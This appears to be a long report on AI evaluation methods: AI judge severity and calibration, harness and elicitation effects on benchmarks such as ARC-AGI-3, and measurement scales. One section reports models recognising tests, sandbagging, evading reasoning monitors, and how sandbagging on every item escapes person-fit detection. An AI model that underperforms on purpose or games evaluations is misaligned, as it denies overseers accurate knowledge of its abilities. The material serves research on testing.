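Two trained people had also marked each English essay, so their scores can be compared with the AI judges'. The two people's average scores differed by about 1% of the scale, while the gap between the highest and lowest AI judges' averages was 15% to 33% of it. A gap across 11 judges will naturally be wider than one between two people, but even on a comparable measure the AI judges varied 8 to 15 times as much. However, *Judging the Judges*, a 2026 conference paper, found that one AI model was about as severe overall as a human expert on a school English assessment.

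Sunkavalli also broke down the variance in the ENEM scores. Differences between essays on the same topic made up 57% of it, differences in judges' severity 17%, disagreements between judges about particular essays 14%, and differences between repeated scores from the same judge 8%. Topics, and judges' reactions to them, made up the rest. If one judge scores essays on a single topic once each, these figures give a generalizability coefficient of about 0.72 and a dependability coefficient of about 0.59.

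Severity also changed whenever a new version of a model replaced an old one:

| Old judge | New judge | Change in average ENEM score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

If a school switched from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 mid-year, its average would appear to fall by 133 points even if the students wrote just as well. The shifts between versions follow no pattern within a company, or even within one family of models, so nobody could predict the next shift from the last. Sunkavalli reached all the models through one online service, and changes in how that service ran them may explain part of the shifts.

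Sunkavalli also tested whether correcting for severity changes the ranking of the judges themselves by how well they agree with people. The correction reversed the order of 16 pairs of judges, but none of the reversals was statistically significant. The largest was 0.029 on the agreement scale, and it would have needed to exceed 0.107 to be significant. The test found no sign of large reversals, though it could have missed small ones.

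### What calibration repairs

The simplest remedy for severity is to have people score a sample of the essays, calculate how far the judge's average is from theirs, and add the difference to all the judge's scores. Sunkavalli tried this on Nova Lite, which averaged 148 points below the human scores. With a cut score of 600, 56% of all the essays had a passing human score but a failing one from the judge. Making this adjustment with a sample of 100 essays reduced that share to 10%.

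But calibration also raised wrongful passes from 1% to 16%, because adding points to every score lifts some weak essays above the pass mark. Overall, 26% of the essays were still on the wrong side of the pass mark, down from 57%. Calibration corrects a judge's average score but not its disagreements with people about particular essays. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the 12 judges should make such decisions unassisted.

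Calibrating the judges with more than ten human-scored essays wouldn't help much. Across all the judges, the typical error on new essays was 191 points without calibration, 167 with ten essays and 160 with 100.

A single fixed correction is also wrong for some essays if a judge's severity depends on the quality of the essay. Compared with human examiners, the judges were harsher on good essays than on weak ones in two of the four sets of English essays. In those sets, a correction that is right on average would leave the best writers' scores too low and the weakest writers' scores too high. The third set showed no such pattern and the fourth showed the opposite, so users need to check how severity varies with quality in their own essays.

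Calibration also stops working when the judge changes. A user can detect this by having the old and new versions score the same fixed set of essays. With 20 essays, this check would detect each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, but reliably detecting the 19-point shift between the Claude Opus versions would take about 100. The check shows the size and direction of a change, but the user still has to recalibrate.

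Averaging repeated scores from one judge makes the result more consistent but doesn't correct for severity. If a judge is 189 points too strict, the average of ten of its scores is still 189 points too low. Nine of the 12 judges were consistent enough with a single score, and the other three needed two.

Halo needs a different remedy, which is to ask for each rating separately. ENEM examiners rate five competencies, and an AI judge that scores all five in one reply may let its general impression of the essay affect each rating. Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation that remained between the five ratings after allowing for the essay's overall quality. Asking separately reduced it from 0.31 to 0.16 for the typical judge in a group of six. It is unclear whether AI judges show more halo than trained people. Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that they might, but a later comparison,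 with the same essays and rating categories for both, found no good evidence of it.

### Why more items can't settle a disagreement between judges

When benchmark scores are noisy, researchers usually add more items. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), a study of 350,000 judgments, shows why this often doesn't help if one AI judge scores them all. Nine judges rated answers to items from several benchmarks on a scale from 0 to 5. The answers came from 42 systems (14 models with three prompts each).

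For ranking, the error variance in a system's average score is roughly

system-by-item variance / number of items
+ system-by-judge variance / number of judges
+ remaining variance / (number of items × number of judges)

Going from 30 items to 3,000 makes the first and third terms a hundred times smaller, but the second stays the same. Suppose a judge likes bullet points and gives one model 0.3 points more than most judges would. Adding items only measures that judge's opinion more precisely, including the extra 0.3. With one judge and unlimited items, the generalizability coefficient can't rise above this ceiling:

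ceiling = system variance / (system variance + system-by-judge variance)

For MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversation tasks, the ceiling was 0.600 with all nine judges. The system-by-judge variance was therefore two thirds as large as the variance between systems. Anand included three of the nine to see how much the choice of judges matters. One was deliberately weak, one was an old model, and one duplicated another judge through a different service. With only the six current judges, the ceiling was 0.798.

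Many researchers want a coefficient of at least 0.8. With 30 items, a benchmark would need 25 judges like those in the larger panel, or five like those in the smaller one, to reach it. Anand's interval for the smaller panel's ceiling runs from 0.68 to 0.87, so it isn't clear that one current judge falls short of 0.8. On the three other sets of items, the ceiling for current judges was between 0.83 and 0.93. A coefficient for a judged benchmark is therefore hard to interpret unless the report names the judges.

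Better instructions can help as much as more judges. Anand's main results used a general rubric for every benchmark. When eight of the judges used MT-Bench's own instructions, 1–10 scale and, for some questions, reference answers, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798 (which matches the earlier figure by coincidence). The number of judges needed fell from 18 to three. Changing the instructions adds no extra calls, but a single judge still has a ceiling.

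Anand also calculated the smallest difference between two systems that one judge could reliably detect. It was 0.54 points on the 0–5 scale for MT-Bench with all its items. The 17 published improvements on MT-Bench that Anand found were all smaller, with a median of 0.17. A gain of that size from a single judge is weak evidence on its own, but the improvements may still be real. The papers used other judges and instructions, and a judge may treat two versions of one system more alike than two unrelated systems, which would make small differences between them easier to detect.

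Human examiners don't necessarily do better than AI judges. On a set of news summaries, Anand compared how much examiners disagreed about particular systems with how much the systems differed. The ratio was 0.07 to 0.13 for AI judges, 0.34 for human experts and 0.67 for crowd workers. This is compatible with Sunkavalli's finding that trained people differ much less in severity, because Anand's ratio excludes harshness or leniency that an examiner applies equally to every system.

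Agreement among judges also doesn't guarantee that they are right. On the same summaries, going from one judge and ten items to nine judges and 50 items raised the generalizability coefficient from 0.71 to 0.96. The rank correlation with the experts' order rose much less, from 0.60 to 0.71.

### Sharing the items among several judges

Using five judges on every answer costs five times as much as using one. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, propose dividing the work instead. (The lead author isn't the Zhu who studied the science checklists.) They had five models answer the MT-Bench questions and also judge all the answers, from 1 to 10:

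| Model | Qwen as judge | Llama | GPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.02 | 8.98 | 8.20 | 9.88 | 8.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.91 | 8.81 | 8.67 | 9.71 | 8.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.96 | 9.06 | 7.91 | 9.62 | 8.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.87 | 8.71 | 6.90 | 8.58 | 7.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 8.39 | 6.09 | 7.16 | 5.99 |

With a cut score of 8, all five models pass if Llama is the judge, four if it is Gemini, three if it is Claude, and two if it is GPT or Qwen. The judges differ in how they rank the models as well as in severity. The Qwen judge ties its own answers with Gemini's for first place, while the other four judges all put Qwen's answers last.

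In CyclicJudge, the judges take turns. With 80 questions and five judges, each judge scores 16 of a model's answers, so the number of calls is the same as with one judge. Suppose two judges score a model 0.6 and 0.3 above the panel's average, one matches the average, and two score the model 0.3 and 0.6 below it. These differences add up to zero, so they cancel when every judge scores the same number of answers. The questions need to be shuffled first, or one judge might get most of the mathematics questions.

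Zhu and colleagues compared four ways of using five judge calls per question. They counted how often each way put a different model first from the one that the full panel preferred:

| Method | Different model in first place |
|---|---|
| One judge scores everything | 51% |
| A randomly chosen judge scores each answer | 33% |
| All five judges score one answer per question | 27% |
| Judges take turns over five answers per question | 20% |

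The rates are high partly because the panel's top two models were only 0.03 points apart, so small errors could swap them. On MindEval, a test of mental-health support, the leader was half a point ahead. A single judge gave a different winner there 20% of the time, and the other three methods never did.

Having the judges take turns removes the average differences between them, including each judge's average preference for a particular model. It doesn't remove disagreements about particular questions, which remain as noise. It also can't remove a bias that all five judges share, because the panel's average is the standard. If all five are more lenient than human experts, the final score will be higher than the experts' score, so anyone using a cut score still has to calibrate the panel on human-scored answers. That calibration may not carry over to another test, since Gemini 3 Flash was the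 most lenient judge on MT-Bench but one of the harshest on MindEval.

### Asking which answer is better

When a judge compares two answers instead of scoring each one, its severity applies to both and cancels out. Anand tested this by having four judges compare systems' answers with those of a fixed opponent, GPT-4o-mini. The ceiling for a single judge was 0.986, with an interval from 0.934 to 1.000. Only 11 systems had complete results, but even the lower end of that interval is above the ceiling for every set of items that judges scored one answer at a time.

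However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. So at least 8.6% of the comparisons must have had a different winner when the answers were swapped, and the two verdicts in each of those can't both be right. The advantage is larger than the median improvement of 7.0 points in the 53 published win-rate comparisons that Anand collected. It also varied between systems, reaching 25 points for one, so subtracting 8.6 points from every result wouldn't correct for it.

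Running each comparison in both orders and averaging removes the advantage from presentation order, but requires twice as many calls. Win rates still contain chance error, which more items can reduce. With one judge, the smallest difference in win rate that Anand's design could reliably detect was about 19 points with 30 items and about 10 points with 500.

Pairwise comparison avoids the problem of severity but, like Arena's ratings, can't show whether a model is good enough for a particular job. A tester who needs to know that could replace GPT-4o-mini's answers with ones that human experts consider just good enough. The win rate would then estimate how often the model beats that minimum, though the experts who chose the answers may themselves be strict or lenient.

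## How can a test hide the limits of what a model can do?

Even when the scoring is correct, a model may be able to do more or less than its score suggests. A test with too few hard or easy items can hide a model's limits. A poor setup or deliberate underperformance can make a model look weaker than it is, while memorised items and lucky guesses make it look stronger.

### Ceilings and floors

A ceiling effect occurs when a test is too easy to separate strong test-takers or to show where they fail. The ARC Prize Foundation runs three ARC-AGI benchmarks of increasing difficulty. ARC Prize's *Results* lists ten releases since June 2026 with exactly 98.5% on the first of them. On the second, the same ten range from 89.2% to 95.8%. On the third, which consists of small games with no instructions, one of the ten, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 35% and another, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100%. (Differences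 in setup, covered below, may explain part of that gap.)

A floor effect is the same problem at the bottom of the scale. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that every leading model scored below 1% when ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026. The scoring rule makes such low scores more likely, because the score on each level is the ratio of the actions a person needs to the actions the model uses, squared. A model that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. A model can therefore score near zero because it solves almost nothing or because it uses far more actions than a person would.

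The rule also caps the score for each level at 100%. GPT-6 Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A model that only matched the baseline on every level would also score 100%.

A perfect score sets a lower limit on ability but no upper limit. Suppose a test has 100 items of difficulty 0 on the Rasch scale. A model with an ability of 3.5 passes each item 97% of the time and has about a 5% chance of passing all 100. A weaker model would be even less likely to get full marks, so a perfect score is good evidence of an ability above 3.5. But a model at 6 and a model at 60 should both score 100% or very close to it. Similarly, a score of 0% is good evidence of an ability below −3.5 but can't show how far below. Harder items are needed to measure a model that scores 100%, and easier items to measure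 one that scores 0%. As described earlier, a weaker model can certify the harder items, so they don't have to come from someone who could solve them unaided.

### What 30 failures rule out

If a model fails a task 30 times out of 30, it may still be able to do it occasionally. Let p be its true success rate. The chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − p)^30, if the attempts are independent. The largest p that still gives this result at least a 5% chance comes from solving

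(1 − p)^30 = 0.05

If a model fails all 30 attempts at a task, the upper limit on its success rate is still 9.5%, with 95% confidence. Statisticians approximate this limit with the rule of three: after n failures and no successes, it is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Attempts, all failures | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
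| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A model with a true success rate of 1% has a 74% chance of failing all 30 attempts. For many uses, it hardly matters if a test misses such a rare success, because a tool that works once in 100 tries is useless for them. But someone who wants to break into a computer system may need only one success, and can expect an average of three in 300 attempts.

The rule accounts only for failures due to chance. If the tester's instructions are misleading or the model lacks a tool it needs, all 30 attempts may fail for the same reason. Another 3,000 failed attempts would lower the limit to 0.1% without fixing the problem. The limit applies only to the model with these instructions and tools, and the model might succeed most of the time with better ones.

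### One model with two scores

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard harness and 100% with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models. A harness, also called a scaffold, is the software that gives a model its task and carries out its actions. With the standard harness, a model has to write down any information it will need on later moves. The adapted harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises the conversation when it gets long.

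These are some recent results on ARC Prize's unpublished semi-private games. The GPT-6.2 figures come from ARC Prize's announcement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, and the Claude figures come from his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

| Model | Standard harness | Harness adapted to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 54.9% | 98.2% |
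| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

OpenAI had pointed out the problem in July, when its GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the same benchmark. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only a sixth as much text.

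A different harness raised the same model's score on those games to 95.35%. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened, and use it to plan. They also reran any game with a score below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, which can only raise the total. Even so, most of the rise from 13.3% must come from the harness.

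ARC Prize now publishes two scores for GPT-6.2 Astra, one from a standard harness and one from an adapted harness, because they measure different things. The standard harness compares models under identical, minimal conditions, while the adapted one measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize had in July defended using only the standard harness as the fair way to compare models.

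Both figures depend on the harness as well as the model, since a model can't play a game without one. The 100% is more relevant to a company that will use GPT-6.2 Astra through OpenAI's own products, which have these memory features. It also shows that the model can work out games like these. The 70.3% shows how much of this ability remains when the model has to manage its own notes.

The best objection to adapted harnesses is that some of the intelligence may come from the person who wrote them. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a handmade harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. That harness contained a strategy for one game, so the 97.1% score is poor evidence of what the model can do elsewhere. The objection is much weaker against OpenAI's two settings, which contain no information about any game.

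The harness can also change what testers conclude about other settings. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum effort, so extra reasoning seems to matter a lot. With the adapted harness, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six effort settings.

### How much can better elicitation add?

Elicitation means the prompts, tools, attempts and computing budget used to draw out a model's best performance. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model scored and what it could have scored with better elicitation. Researchers can compare only the setups they have, so they can't measure the whole gap, because an untried setup may always do better.

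*ReCreate* (2026) compared five harnesses that all used GPT-4o to repair 300 reported faults in real software. The best harness fixed 147, or 49%. Together the five fixed 184, or 61%, but only 52 faults were fixed by every harness. A tester with one harness would have missed at least 37 faults that the model could repair. Some of the difference is probably luck, since five attempts give more chances of success than one. To get all 184 repairs, a user would also have to run all five harnesses and recognise which repairs worked.

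A newer model may depend less on its harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects published results on SWE-bench, the family of coding tests from which those 300 faults came. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with a harness of about 100 lines of code, 77.6% with a much more elaborate one, and 80.9% in its developer's own test. But higher scores leave less room for a harness to improve them, and on ARC-AGI-3 the harness can still make a large difference to the newest models' scores.

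Extra computing is another way to improve elicitation. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave models larger budgets and let them resubmit answers. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, the extra budget helped little. The models may have lacked medical knowledge that more thinking couldn't supply. The study also suggests that the judge's scores may have been close to their maximum, or that the harness didn't suit the task. It describes its results as a conservative lower bound on what more computing can achieve.

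METR treats its time horizons as lower bounds too. According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), METR spent two to three engineer-weeks adjusting harnesses for two of its models, which is more time than most researchers can spend. The same paper cites an audit by Gringras and Salahshoor of 4,766 papers that evaluated language models. The median paper was 10.85 points behind the best available conditions on the Epoch Capabilities Index, more than half the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Readers who assume that a typical paper's findings about what language models can't do apply to current models are therefore likely to underestimate those models.

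### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises it is being tested. The model may then behave differently than it does in ordinary use. If it underperforms on purpose, researchers call this sandbagging.

In about 13% of one set of conversations, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, said that it was being tested, and it generally behaved unusually well after noticing. Anthropic's researchers then weakened the model's internal representations of a situation being fake. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that the model mentioned tests less often and, in some cases, misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so its awareness of being tested explained only part of its good behavior.

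Counting only explicit remarks misses cases where a model notices a test without mentioning it. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.2 recognised OpenAI's existing evaluations 99.72% of the time. That figure isn't comparable with the 13%, because the models, tests and methods of measurement differ. OpenAI has since built evaluations that imitate real use more closely, which sharply reduced the rate. It also compared the misbehaviour rates predicted by these evaluations with the rates seen after release. For all but one kind of misbehaviour, the predicted rate was within a factor of ten of the real one. This is a useful check, although a tenfold error would still be large for many decisions.

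Awareness of being tested can lower a model's score even when the model doesn't intend to fail. In Vending-Bench, a model runs a simulated business and tries to make money. Andon Labs, which runs the test, found that Claude Fable 5.2 suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were traps. It placed small orders, missed out on bulk discounts, and made less money than expected. It also negotiated badly and had trouble with memory, so caution explains only part of the result.

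Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to establish, because a model that holds back may give the same wrong answers as one that lacks the ability. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the document describing the model's safety tests, acknowledges that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it" (quoted by Transformer). The system card for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reports more signs that the model could tell it was being tested. In some tests, the newer model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

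In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz suspects that the newer model underperformed. Its scores on some of OpenAI's biology tests fell slightly, while one outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, could explain the difference. But the groups used different tests, and OpenAI had also changed which dangerous requests the model refuses, which could lower some scores. The mixed results justify investigating but don't show that the model sandbagged.

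Testers can at least separate refusals from wrong answers. If a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and refuses 20, counting every refusal as a success gives 70%, the most it could have scored by answering the refused questions too. This calculation still treats all 30 wrong answers as failures, though some might be deliberate.

### Looking for improbable answers

In the earlier example of ten ordered items, a model was very unlikely to fail the easiest one and pass the next five. A person-fit statistic measures how unlikely a test-taker's whole pattern of answers is, given their estimated ability. In human testing, a very unlikely pattern can be a sign of cheating or carelessness.

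Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (August 2026), tried this on language models using safety benchmarks, where a safe response, usually a refusal of a harmful request, counts as correct. "Ability" here therefore means caution, and sandbagging means being more cautious under test than usual. The researchers told some models to sandbag, either throughout the test or only on certain items, and then tried to detect those models without using their normal results. They set the detection threshold so that the method would wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models.

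The method flagged 90% to 97% of cases in which a model changed its behaviour on only some items, but only 35% of cases in which the model changed its behaviour on every item. A model that is more cautious everywhere produces much the same pattern as a model that is naturally more cautious, so the change is hard to detect. Similarly, a capable model that failed all the items above a chosen difficulty would look like an ordinary weaker model.

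An auditor needs an earlier result for comparison to catch a change on every item. A second check, which compared each model's caution with its previous estimate, caught 84% of these cases. The two checks together caught 94% to 97% of all altered runs. But an auditor testing a new model has no earlier estimate, or has one made when the model may already have been holding back.

A flag is also weak evidence on its own if few models sandbag. Suppose five models in 100 sandbag on selected items. A method that catches 90% of them and flags 10% of the rest would flag about 14 models, of which only four or five are sandbagging. Models that aren't sandbagging can produce odd patterns too, since they sometimes fail items that should be easy for them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that their models were following instructions, and that a model trained to avoid detection might be harder to catch.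 It is also unclear from their study how well the method would work on capability tests.

### Scores that overstate ability

Contamination means that a model saw test items, or close copies, during training. Suppose a model has memorised 20% of a test's items and can solve 60% of new ones. Its expected score is 20% + 0.6 × 80%, or 68%, which is eight points above its score on new items. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) reports that small, old models deliberately trained on the public test items of HELM, a well-known collection of benchmarks, rivalled the leading models on some of the tests without becoming generally capable. This proves that a high score on a public test can come from memorised answers, but it doesn't prove that the leading models' scores did.

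The most direct check for memorisation is to write new items of the same kind and difficulty. OpenAI did this with recently published security flaws when it tested GPT-6 Astra. If the score falls, memorisation is a likely cause, but the new items may also be harder. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on ARC-AGI-3's public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, but those two scores alone aren't enough to tell whether memorisation or harder games caused the drop.

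A model can also benefit from practice on similar tasks without having seen the test items. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, almost four times the previous record. ARC Prize attributed the gain to better reasoning, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic had developed the model after the benchmark's format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games written by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and it scored lower than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on games like those in ARC-AGI-3. If so, Opus 5 may well have learned something useful, but its ARC-AGI-3 score overstates how well it handles other types of games.

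Guessing raises scores on multiple-choice tests, but testers can correct for it. If each question has four options, a model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest should score 60% + 0.25 × 40%, or 70%. A tester can reverse the calculation: (0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.60. Guessing alone scores about 25%, so a model that scores 27% may know almost nothing. The correction assumes that guesses are blind. If the model that knows 60% of the answers can also rule out two options on each remaining question, it should score 80%, and the formula would overestimate its knowledge at 73%.

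### Correct definitions without correct use

A person who can explain what a haiku is can usually recognise one. Exams can cover only a small part of a subject, so they rely on this kind of connection. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this connection may not hold for AI.

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that people misunderstand a concept in only a few consistent ways, so a small set of questions, which they call a keystone, can rule out all of those misunderstandings. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku they write, and one good question will reveal it. But if models misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, a model can answer every keystone question correctly and still have the concept wrong. They call this potemkin understanding,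 after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

Researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, it then had to use the concept by classifying examples, writing new ones, and editing examples so that they did or didn't fit.

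| Task | Potemkin rate, all models | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Writing | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| Editing | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.52 |

The potemkin rate for writing and editing is the share of wrong answers, so the models failed about 40% of the time. For classifying, the researchers doubled the share of wrong answers, because a model that guesses gets half of the yes-or-no questions right. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models got about 28% of the classifications wrong, which is still a lot for concepts they had just defined correctly.

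The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that people who can define a concept correctly must understand it. Many students can describe a Shakespearean sonnet accurately but would struggle to write one in the right metre. A good exam also includes several kinds of question, not just a request for a definition. Some of the models' errors may be matters of opinion, since behavioural scientists decided which Reddit posts showed a psychological bias. It is hard to say how unusual the models' failures are without results from people who gave correct definitions and then did the same tasks.

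In the study's best-known example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't. Mancoridis and colleagues take such contradictions as evidence that the model's grasp of the concept is incoherent. But a model that can spot its mistake might also correct it if the test let it check and revise its work. The failure would then be partly due to how the model was tested. Testing models with and without a chance to revise would help separate these explanations.

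All seven models are now old, so the rates don't describe current systems, but the criticism of tests still applies. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that an exam score predicts how a model will do on similar questions, but the wider claim that the model can use what the exam covers needs evidence from tasks where it does.

### Rankings and claims of inability

Like the harder ImageNet images described earlier, these problems don't change a ranking if they affect every model about equally. On ARC-AGI-3, however, the standard harness lowers some models' scores much more than others'. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by almost nine points with the standard harness but loses by about two with the adapted harnesses.

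Prompts can also hide the limits of what a model can do. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) compared six models on seven benchmarks, first with HELM's usual prompts and then with better ones. Smaller open models improved the most, o3 Mini improved little, and the ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks. Using the same prompt for every model therefore doesn't guarantee a fair ranking, because the prompt may suit one model better than another.

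A claim that a model lacks an ability is easier to disprove than a ranking, because one real success is enough. In July 2026, no leading model on the ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard had passed the first level of one public game. With OpenAI's two settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels. The leaderboard's ranking may still have been right, but it would have been wrong to conclude from it that models couldn't play the game.

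The claim that no current model can do a task is even harder to support than the same claim about one model. Suppose five models all fail a task, and each has an independent 90% chance of having been tested with an adequate setup. The chance that all five setups were adequate is 0.9^5, or 59%. There is a 41% chance that at least one was inadequate, in which case the claim has no good support. A developer's report that a model is below a safety threshold also lacks good support if the test setup was inadequate. Publishing the harness, the number of attempts and the computing budget, where that is safe, lets other teams look for a setup in which the model succeeds.

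## Do capability scales measure a real quantity?

A model that solves more tasks than another under fair conditions is probably more capable, but it is harder to say how much more. Suppose a company's three successive best models score 130, 140 and 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The two gains in capability are equal only if the ECI is an interval scale, on which equal differences in score represent equal differences in the thing measured. Celsius is an interval scale because going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same rise in temperature as going from 20 to 30. Its zero is arbitrary, so it isn't a ratio scale, and 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10.

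Anyone who claims that AI progress is speeding up or slowing down needs at least an interval scale. They also need to say what is increasing, since a gain in answering benchmark questions may not be an equal gain in anything else.

### Michell's objection

Joel Michell, an Australian psychologist, has argued since the 1990s that psychometricians assign numbers to abilities without first testing whether those abilities are quantities. Length is a quantity because lengths add up, as anyone can check by laying two rods end to end. Michell argues that mathematical ability may not have that kind of structure, and that whether it does is an empirical question. Psychologists mostly assumed that it does, relying on S. S. Stevens's 1946 definition, which counts any assignment of numbers by a rule as measurement.

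Nobody can lay two abilities end to end, but in 1964 Duncan Luce and John Tukey published an indirect test that uses only the order of the results. Suppose three models have these success rates on three kinds of item:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 60% | 55% |
| Model B | 70% | 50% | 40% |
| Model C | 50% | 45% | 20% |

The models rank in the same order on every item, with A first and C last. If ability and ease are quantities that add up, then items 1 and 2 must differ more in ease than A and B do in ability, because B does better on item 1 than A does on item 2. Similarly, items 2 and 3 must differ more in ease than B and C do in ability, because C does better on item 2 than B does on item 3. Together, these differences imply that C should do better on item 1 than A does on item 3, but C scores 50% and A scores 55%. No numbers for ability and ease can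 therefore reproduce this table, whatever the shape of the curve that turns their sum into a success rate. Real success rates contain chance error, so a tester would need many attempts before trusting a five-point difference.

Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh gave the best-known reply in 2004. They argued that psychometricians do test the assumption, because an IRT model makes predictions that data can contradict. The test covers several assumptions at once, but so do most tests in physics. This is a good answer to the charge that nobody tests the assumption, but a weaker defense of equal intervals, because curves with different intervals often fit the same data about equally well.

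Another reply is that a scale's intervals can come to be justified over time. People used thermometers long before they had a theory of heat, and mercury and alcohol thermometers disagreed until better theory and instruments resolved the differences. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, applies Michell's objection to AI and takes this reply seriously. But the differences between early thermometers were small, whereas some measures of AI progress rise in a straight line and others exponentially.

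### Rasch, varying slopes or order only

The case for equal intervals is strongest under the Rasch model, where one extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.72 on every item. An AI model with a 50% chance on one item goes up to 73%, and an AI model with a 10% chance on another goes up to 23%. Both gains are one unit in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. The comparison between two AI models should therefore be the same whichever items they take.

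A one-unit increase in ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every item only if all items have the same discrimination. The same increase multiplies the odds by 7.4 on an item with a discrimination of 2, but by only 1.6 on an item with a discrimination of 0.5.

Supporters of the Rasch model treat it as a standard that the data must meet. As Sachdeva and Boudol describe this position, a poor fit is information about the items, the raters or the trait, and analysts shouldn't change the model to remove it. Users of other IRT models instead add parameters, such as discrimination, until the model fits the items they have.

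Requiring every item to fit the Rasch model can remove important content from a test. Suppose 30 of the 100 items in a coding test are debugging tasks that separate models twice as sharply as the rest. Dropping them gives the other 70 items an equal-interval scale, but the score no longer covers debugging, which is a serious loss for a criterion-referenced reading. The good fit of the remaining items is also weak evidence that ability is a quantity, because the analyst selected them for their fit.

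Michell also points out that the Rasch model's intervals come, oddly, from test-takers' inconsistency. If every item separated test-takers perfectly, the intervals would vanish and the results would form a Guttman scale, which gives only the test-takers' order. Lewis suggests in response that a perfectly sharp item isn't necessarily a better instrument, because it shows only whether a test-taker is above or below one point, while an item with a gradual response curve also gives information about how far away they are. This response works only if the inconsistency reflects ability and isn't just noise.

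Mokken scaling requires that one ability account for the results and that the chance of success on each item never fall as ability rises. It doesn't otherwise restrict the shape of the curve relating ability to success. The number of correct answers then ranks test-takers by ability but doesn't determine how far apart they are, so abilities of 1, 2 and 3 fit the results exactly as well as abilities of 1, 2 and 10. A stricter version also requires that the items' curves never cross, so that the items have the same order of difficulty for everyone.

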